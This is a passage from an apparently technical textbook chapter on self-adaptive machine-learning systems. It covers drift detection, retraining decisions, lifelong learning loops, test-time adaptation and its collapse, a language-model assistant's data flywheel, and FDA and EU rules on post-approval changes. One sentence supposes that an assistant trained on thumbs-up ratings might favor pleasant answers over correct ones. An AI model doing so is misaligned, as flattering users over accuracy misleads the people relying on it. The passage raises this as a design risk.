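Cámara, Troya and colleagues (2022), in *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that this is a general weakness of the field. Most methods deal with one kind of uncertainty at a time, although different kinds are rarely independent and often make each other worse. Mahdavi Hezavehi lists six sources of uncertainty: the models, the adaptation functions, the goals, the environment, the resources and the managed system. A single drive in the rain can involve several of them if there is water on the lens, the brakes are worn, the oracle learned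 from simulated raindrops and the computer is too busy to run the oracle on every frame.

One proposed remedy is to develop modelling languages that can describe interactions between uncertainties. *Addressing the Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Software-intensive Systems* (2022), by Cámara, Calinescu and colleagues, sets out what these languages would need, but it is a research agenda and not yet a tool. Until such tools exist, developers can search for dangerous combinations of conditions before release, as Enki does when it varies raindrops, brightness and contrast together. They can then tighten any relaxed goal that contributes to a failure.

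Researchers also disagree about what such checks can achieve when a change is unanticipated. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a survey of researchers in the field, a majority agreed that self-adaptive systems can deal with unanticipated change, but the survey also describes this ability as debated. Checking a goal such as "keep a metre away from every object" can reveal the effects of an unforeseen cause, as long as a working sensor measures the distance. If the unforeseen condition affects that sensor, the system checks the goal against a wrong reading and may miss a violation.

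*SURE A Catalog of Uncertainties and RELAXed Requirements for Self Adaptive Systems* (2025) reports that specification languages for uncertainty remain largely theoretical and are hardly used in practice, which it attributes to a lack of good examples. Its catalogue of relaxed requirements is meant to provide such examples. A developer who copies a requirement from it should keep the structure but work out the limits again, because a tolerance that is harmless for a rover at walking pace may be far too loose for a car.

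## Changing the learned model during operation

Slowing down, switching to another detector and stopping all leave the neural networks as they were at release. These responses work poorly when the change is lasting. Suppose a city fills up with electric scooters, and none of the car's detectors were trained on images of them. A car that slows down at every warning may be safe, but it will stay slow for years. Switching detectors won't help either, so a person or a program has to change the network.

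Casimiro, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems*, treat changing the learned model as another adaptation tactic. The control loop can then choose to retrain a network just as it can choose to lower a speed limit. But lowering a speed limit has a predictable effect and is easy to undo, whereas a retrained network may behave differently on any image.

### Detecting drift

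Data drift when their statistical properties change over time. A single odd image is only an outlier, so a drift detector compares groups of data, such as this week's images with last month's. Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | How often each kind of input occurs | Autumn brings more images of rain |
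| Target drift | The right answer for the same input | A burst of network traffic means an attack on one day and normal weekend use on another |
| Novel class appearance | The set of possible answers | Scooters appear in the city |

A program can detect covariate drift from the inputs alone. Pure target drift leaves the inputs looking the same, so detecting it requires someone to find the correct answers for at least a sample. Scooters may change the images enough to set off an alarm, but someone still has to label the new objects.

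Covariate drift is also weak evidence that a network needs retraining. Guérin and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar inputs from wrong outputs for single images, and the same distinction applies to drift. For example, a detector that works well in rain doesn't need retraining just because it rains more often.

Labelled data can show whether a detector's performance has fallen, but it takes many labels. If a detector normally finds 88% of objects, its measured recall on 100 labelled objects has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a real fall of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 objects the standard error is about one point, and the same fall would be easy to detect. A team that labels 100 objects a day would therefore need a week or more to be reasonably sure, and the detector would be missing people in the meantime.

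### Deciding whether to retrain

Retraining takes money and computing time, and its benefits are delayed. In *A Probabilistic Model Checking Approach to Self-adapting Machine Learning Systems*, Casimiro, Garlan and colleagues (2021) calculate whether to retrain. They describe the learned component by its confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true category, the share of cases the component puts in each category. They then model separately how much retraining would improve the matrix and how much a better matrix would improve the whole system's performance.

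For the first, they use a simple formula:

gain in accuracy = (100 − present accuracy) × number of new examples × impact factor

With an initial accuracy of 95%, six new examples and an impact factor of 0.1, the formula gives a gain of three percentage points. With ten new examples, it gives 100% accuracy, which is too optimistic. Casimiro and colleagues acknowledge that the true relation may not be linear and that gains should level off.

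One example is a scheduler that sends computing jobs to the faster of two platforms. Its learned component picks the right platform for 95% of familiar jobs but only 50% of jobs of a new type. At each job, a model checker called PRISM, which calculates the best policy for a system with random events, determines whether to retrain the component. When unfamiliar jobs are common, retraining is worthwhile even at a fairly high price. The highest acceptable price falls as retraining takes longer. When both platforms are likely to be equally fast, retraining is rarely worthwhile because a wrong choice then does no harm.

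A simplified version of the comparison fits on one line:

net benefit = daily saving × (days the new conditions last − days of delay) − cost of retraining

In an invented example, a robot sorts 10,000 parcels a day. New packaging has raised its error rate to 5%, and retraining would lower it to 2%. Each error costs €0.50, so retraining would save €150 a day. Labelling, training and testing would cost €2,000.

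| Case | Conditions last | Delay | Saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 days | 5 days | €3,750 | €1,750 |
| Slow retraining | 30 days | 20 days | €1,500 | −€500 |
| Short-lived packaging | 15 days | 5 days | €1,500 | −€500 |
| Half the errors are harmless | 30 days | 5 days | €1,875 | −€125 |

Retraining is justified only in the first case, although it would improve accuracy equally in all four. If there is a 10% chance that retraining achieves nothing, the expected benefit in the first case falls to €1,375, so retraining is still justified.

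The current error rate is the hardest quantity to obtain, and the scheduler experiment assumes that the system already has it. A 2024 study extended the approach to fraud detection, where the true status of a payment may stay unknown for a long time, so the system has to estimate how well its model still performs. On a public data set, the resulting strategies came significantly closer to the best possible strategy than did retraining at fixed intervals or after a drop in quality.

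Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* describes a related rule from 2025. The rule forecasts a range of costs for retraining the model and another for keeping it, and calls for retraining only if a chosen quantile of the cost is lower for retraining. The operator needs some records of past performance and a rough estimate of how the two kinds of cost compare.

For a car that misses pedestrians, the developer has to set a minimum recall first, rather than rely on a price per error. The car also needs a safe fallback until a better network is ready. The calculation can then help choose between networks and schedules that meet the minimum.

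### A second loop that updates the learner

A planner that relies on machine learning can go out of date. In *Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) add a second loop above the usual one that adapts the system. This second loop monitors the first and updates its learned models, but leaves the rest of the software unchanged.

They tested the design on a simulated network of 15 battery-powered sensors, similar to the campus network that Weyns and colleagues used. The first loop has 216 configurations to choose from, and a learned model predicts the packet loss and energy use of each. Every 20 cycles, the second loop does the following:

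1. It collects the latest readings, predictions and actions.
2. It compares them with the data from every situation it already knows. For each known situation it keeps an autoencoder, and a statistical test checks whether the autoencoder's output on the new data differs from its output on the old.
3. If the new data differ from all the known situations, it records a new one and trains an autoencoder for it.
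4. It retrains the prediction model on up to 1,000 recent records from the matching situation.

The simulation ran for 1,500 cycles, about ten days, with two periods of strong radio interference such as nearby building machinery might cause. The table gives median packet loss in the run with interference:

| Method | Packet loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice in every cycle | 8.8% |
| Learner without the second loop | 19.6% |
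| Same learner with the second loop | 11.5% |
| Second loop with a choice of two learners | 10.0% |

The second loop removed most of the damage. Gheibi and Weyns call the result similar to the best possible one, but with a single learner the network still lost about 30% more messages than necessary.

An older method, which retrains on all past data in every cycle, did about equally well. But the data keep growing, and after about 6,500 cycles, or roughly six weeks, one update would take longer than the 9.5 minutes available for a decision. The experiment therefore mainly supports the second loop as a way to save computing time. It doesn't test an obvious alternative that needs less computation, which is to retrain on the latest 1,000 records without sorting them into situations.

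The loop found 18 situations in a run with only two periods of interference. Some may be real variations in the radio noise, and a few may be due to chance. The test wrongly rejects a matching situation in up to 2.5% of checks, so 75 checks would give up to about two false discoveries. The test could also miss a slight change, because 20 new records are too few to reveal one.

A second experiment dealt with slow drift. A classifier had to identify the gas in a tank from the readings of 16 sensors, which age or get dirty. The data came from three years of real sensor recordings. Over about 13,700 cycles, average accuracy was 35% for a classifier that never changed, 77% for one retrained on each previous batch of data, and 88% with the second loop. The second loop also has a human operator check the five most doubtful readings whenever it detects a new situation, so some of its 11-point advantage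 over retraining may come from the extra labels.

People are harder to replace with software when a system can no longer meet its original goals. After enough drift, for example, no configuration of a sensor network may meet the original limits on packet loss and energy use. In Gheibi and Weyns's approach, the second loop groups the configurations that are now possible and shows the groups to an operator, who ranks them. Software can detect that the network must either lose more messages or drain its batteries faster, but which is worse depends on what the network is for.

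### Test-time adaptation

Both kinds of retraining need labels, which are correct answers that come from people or from later measurements. A car's camera, however, supplies thousands of unlabelled images an hour. In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts itself to these images while producing its normal output.

Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published the best-known method, TENT, in 2021. It uses the entropy of a classifier's output as a substitute for the missing labels. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

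H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one category and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across categories. On clear images, confident outputs are usually right, so TENT changes the network to lower the entropy of its outputs, which makes them more confident.

It changes only a small part of the network, the normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each internal signal x, subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale a and shift b:

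output = a × (x − m) ÷ s + b

Fog makes an image flatter, so the signals inside the network vary less than they did in training. For each batch of images, TENT proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates m and s from the current batch instead of using the values from training, which restores much of the lost contrast.
2. It runs the network and calculates the average entropy of the outputs.
3. It works out how a and b affect this average and moves them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
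4. It keeps the new a and b for the next batch.

On CIFAR-10 pictures with severe artificial noise, blur and weather effects, TENT lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating m and s alone lowered it to 17.3%, so this first step accounts for about 89% of the improvement. It is also much safer than the rest of the method, because it involves no training and keeps nothing from one batch to the next.

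### How entropy minimisation collapses

Low entropy means that a network is confident, not that it is right. Here are invented outputs for a picture of a deer in fog:

| Output | Car | Deer | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Confident and right | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| "Car" for every picture | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

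The second and third rows have the same entropy, so TENT's criterion doesn't favor the right answer. TENT will usually end up with the wrong one, because "car" already has the higher probability. The last row has the lowest entropy, so a network that calls every picture a car satisfies the criterion perfectly.

The network reaches that state gradually. The deer mistaken for a car shifts a and b slightly towards "car". The next doubtful picture is then a little more likely to be classified as a car, which shifts them again. If most images are clear enough, correct answers counteract this drift. If many are doubtful, or if a long queue of traffic fills batch after batch with cars, the network may end up using only a few categories. An alarm based on confidence would not go off, because confidence rises as accuracy falls.

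Entropy minimisation could make a pedestrian detector miss people in rain and fog, which produce weak detections. Suppose the network gives a blurred figure a 40% chance of being a person and a 60% chance of being background. A straightforward use of entropy minimisation would push the prediction further towards background, and the detector would discard a possible pedestrian.

### Resets and more recent benchmarks

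Early experiments tested each kind of disturbance separately and briefly, so they rarely revealed slow collapse. In 2023 Ori Press, Steffen Schneider and colleagues built a benchmark called CCC, in which noise, blur and other disturbances keep changing over millions of images. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a network that never adapted.

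Press and colleagues also tried a deliberately crude method, RDumb, which minimises entropy while ignoring unsuitable images and restores the original network after every 1,000 steps. It matched or beat the more complex methods on every benchmark they tried. Each reset discards everything the network has learned while adapting, so the result suggests that long adaptation had added little of value that the network could not quickly relearn.

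The right interval between resets depends on how fast errors build up. With batches of 64 images and a camera that takes 20 a second, 1,000 steps last about 53 minutes. If fog can make a network collapse in ten minutes, the car could then drive for up to 43 minutes with a useless detector. Resetting more often limits the damage but leaves less time to benefit from adaptation. A car could also run the original network alongside the adapted one and reset when they disagree too often, which would take about twice as much computation.

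In 2025, Lijun Sheng and colleagues compared 15 methods for adapting models that connect images with text, using 15 data sets. Under equal conditions, recent methods gained little over the earliest ones, and higher accuracy often came with less reliable confidence or other losses. ReservoirTTA, also proposed in 2025, keeps several adapted versions of a network and sends each image to the version that suits its visual style. This resembles the stored situations in Gheibi and Weyns's second loop. It helps when conditions such as rain return, because the network doesn't have to start adapting again.

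These are mostly tests of image recognition on fixed sets of images. They can't show what happens when an adapted network steers a car and its steering affects the images it adapts to next.

### The same loop around a language-model assistant

Companies that run language models have a different source of feedback, their users. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, applied the MAPE steps to NVInfo, an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's employees. More than 30,000 people can use it, and about 800 do each week. In industry, a "data flywheel" means using data from operation to improve a system, which then attracts more use and so produces more data.

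NVInfo works in stages. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised sources, such as company policies or the cafeteria menu. Another step rephrases the question before the search. In the first three months, users gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down. The team examined the complaints and chose two faults to repair:

- The router chose the wrong source in 26 of the 495 cases, or 5.25%. A question about vacation days in Canada, for example, went to the list of public holidays instead of the company's policies.
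- Rephrasing distorted the question in an estimated 3.2% of cases. It expanded "RESS", the company's real estate department, to "Resource Planning".

For each fault, the team replaced a language model with 70 billion parameters with one that had 8 billion, and trained the smaller model on examples of the task. The team trained the router on 60% of a set of 685 questions and kept the rest for testing. For rephrasing, the team had only four suitable real examples, so it used another language model to generate 5,000 artificial ones from them.

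| Task | Model | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 70 billion, original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Routing | 8 billion, no training for the task | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Routing | 8 billion, trained for the task | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasing | 70 billion, original | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
| Rephrasing | 8 billion, trained for the task | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

The new router is smaller and faster, but no more accurate overall. Together, the two changes cut about one second from a response time of about 12 seconds, which is a useful saving in processing time but a modest improvement for the person waiting.

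The gain in rephrasing is uncertain. With 500 test examples, the 3.7-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The test examples also came from the same generator and four originals as the training examples, so a model could do well on them by learning patterns specific to that generator, just as a detector can learn that simulated raindrops are always round.

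Finding the faults took more human work than the term "flywheel" implies. A language model acting as a judge flagged 140 questions as wrongly routed, but only 32 were. Without a human check, the new router would have learned from 108 false corrections. Shukla and colleagues say the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but by these numbers 77% is the share of its flags that were wrong.

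The two repairs also address less than 9% of the complaints, and the evaluation uses test sets instead of comparing users' ratings before and after the change. The study is good evidence that the loop can find specific faults in a deployed assistant and make its parts cheaper to run, but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

### What happens to the earlier tests

A test result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Once the network's values change, developers can no longer assume that the result holds or rely on it as evidence in an assurance case. The average score can hide new errors. Suppose the old detector finds 880 of 1,000 test objects and the new one finds 890. The new one may find 40 objects that the old one missed but miss 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are mostly children, the update has made the car more dangerous. Developers therefore have to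 compare the two versions object by object, especially in the groups that matter most for safety.

Other parts of the system depend on the old network too. A behaviour oracle was trained to predict when the old detector fails, and a conformal threshold was calculated from drives with that detector. The system can keep using both after an update, even though they are wrong for the new detector. The developer has to rebuild the oracle's archives and recalculate the threshold before the new detector takes over.

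Frequent updates make it hard to gather enough evidence about any one version. If a developer first installs an update in 100 cars that each make four drives a day, it takes 75 days to collect the 30,000 failure-free drives needed to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. With a new version every week, no version reaches that total. Test-time adaptation makes this even harder, because each car soon has its own version of the network.

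Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing changes to a small group of users first, monitoring accuracy and speed, and preparing to restore the old version if needed. A car can also run a new detector in the background, without control of the brakes, and record where it disagrees with the old one. This catches many faults at little risk, but it can't show how the car would behave with the new detector in use, because the old one still determines where the car goes.

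### Forgetting what worked before

Training a network on new data changes weights that it also uses for old tasks. A detector that trains for a month on images of snow may get worse at finding cyclists in summer. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Gheibi and Weyns list it as an open problem for lifelong learning in real systems, and Shukla and colleagues leave it for future work.

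To keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks, developers can mix old examples into every round of training. They can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks, but too strong a penalty stops the network from learning much. Keeping a separate model for each situation avoids overwriting if the system recognises the situation correctly. If it mistakes heavy fog for snow, it will use a model that wasn't trained on fog.

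Systems that use these methods still need to keep running old tests, as Gabor and colleagues proposed for co-evolution. Data from current operation can't replace those tests because data collected in January, for example, don't cover summer conditions.

### Learning from wrong feedback

Retraining a detector on its own output can train it to miss people. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the detector YOLO11m missed 58% of people in rain. If a program retrained it on its own detections in rain, the people it missed would be labelled as background. The new network would then learn that figures in the rain are not pedestrians, and it would match its training labels better than the old one.

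A car has some independent sources of correction. Radar may detect a person whom the camera missed, and when the driver brakes suddenly, that moment is worth checking. But radar may also miss a child beside a parked van, and the driver may have braked for something else.

Users' ratings have similar faults. A system that receives some 2,000 different questions a week collected about 1,200 ratings in three months, so the ratings cover only a small share of its answers. Shukla and colleagues add that unhappy users are more likely to respond and often don't know the cause of the problem. An assistant that learned directly from thumbs-up ratings might also favor pleasant answers over correct ones. In a public system, attackers could submit false ratings.

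### Rules on changes after approval

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, and a manufacturer who changes it in a way that could affect safety has to apply again. For software that learns, this could mean an application for every update. The United States and the European Union both allow manufacturers to get certain changes approved in advance.

In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power for medical devices in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan has three parts:

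- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be controlled

For example, a plan might allow a program that finds tumours in scans to retrain on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds a stated share of the tumours in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could release these updates without a new application. A version for a different disease would fall outside the plan. The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer must explain how it will test them.

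The EU AI Act uses a similar principle for high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale and again after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, as happens in the detector that learns from its own misses.

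These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Cars have their own approval rules, and most of the Act's requirements don't apply to them directly.

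Advance approval suits what Laprie called foreseen changes. A manufacturer can plan for a new scanner and write a test for it, but not for a condition that nobody has thought of, and such conditions are a main reason to let a system learn in operation. Advance approval suits test-time adaptation even less, because the network changes with every batch and there is no time to test it between changes. A manufacturer could instead ask for approval of limits, such as which values may change, by how much, and how soon the system must restore the original network. It would then have to show that every network within those limits is safe enough, which is much harder than testing one network.
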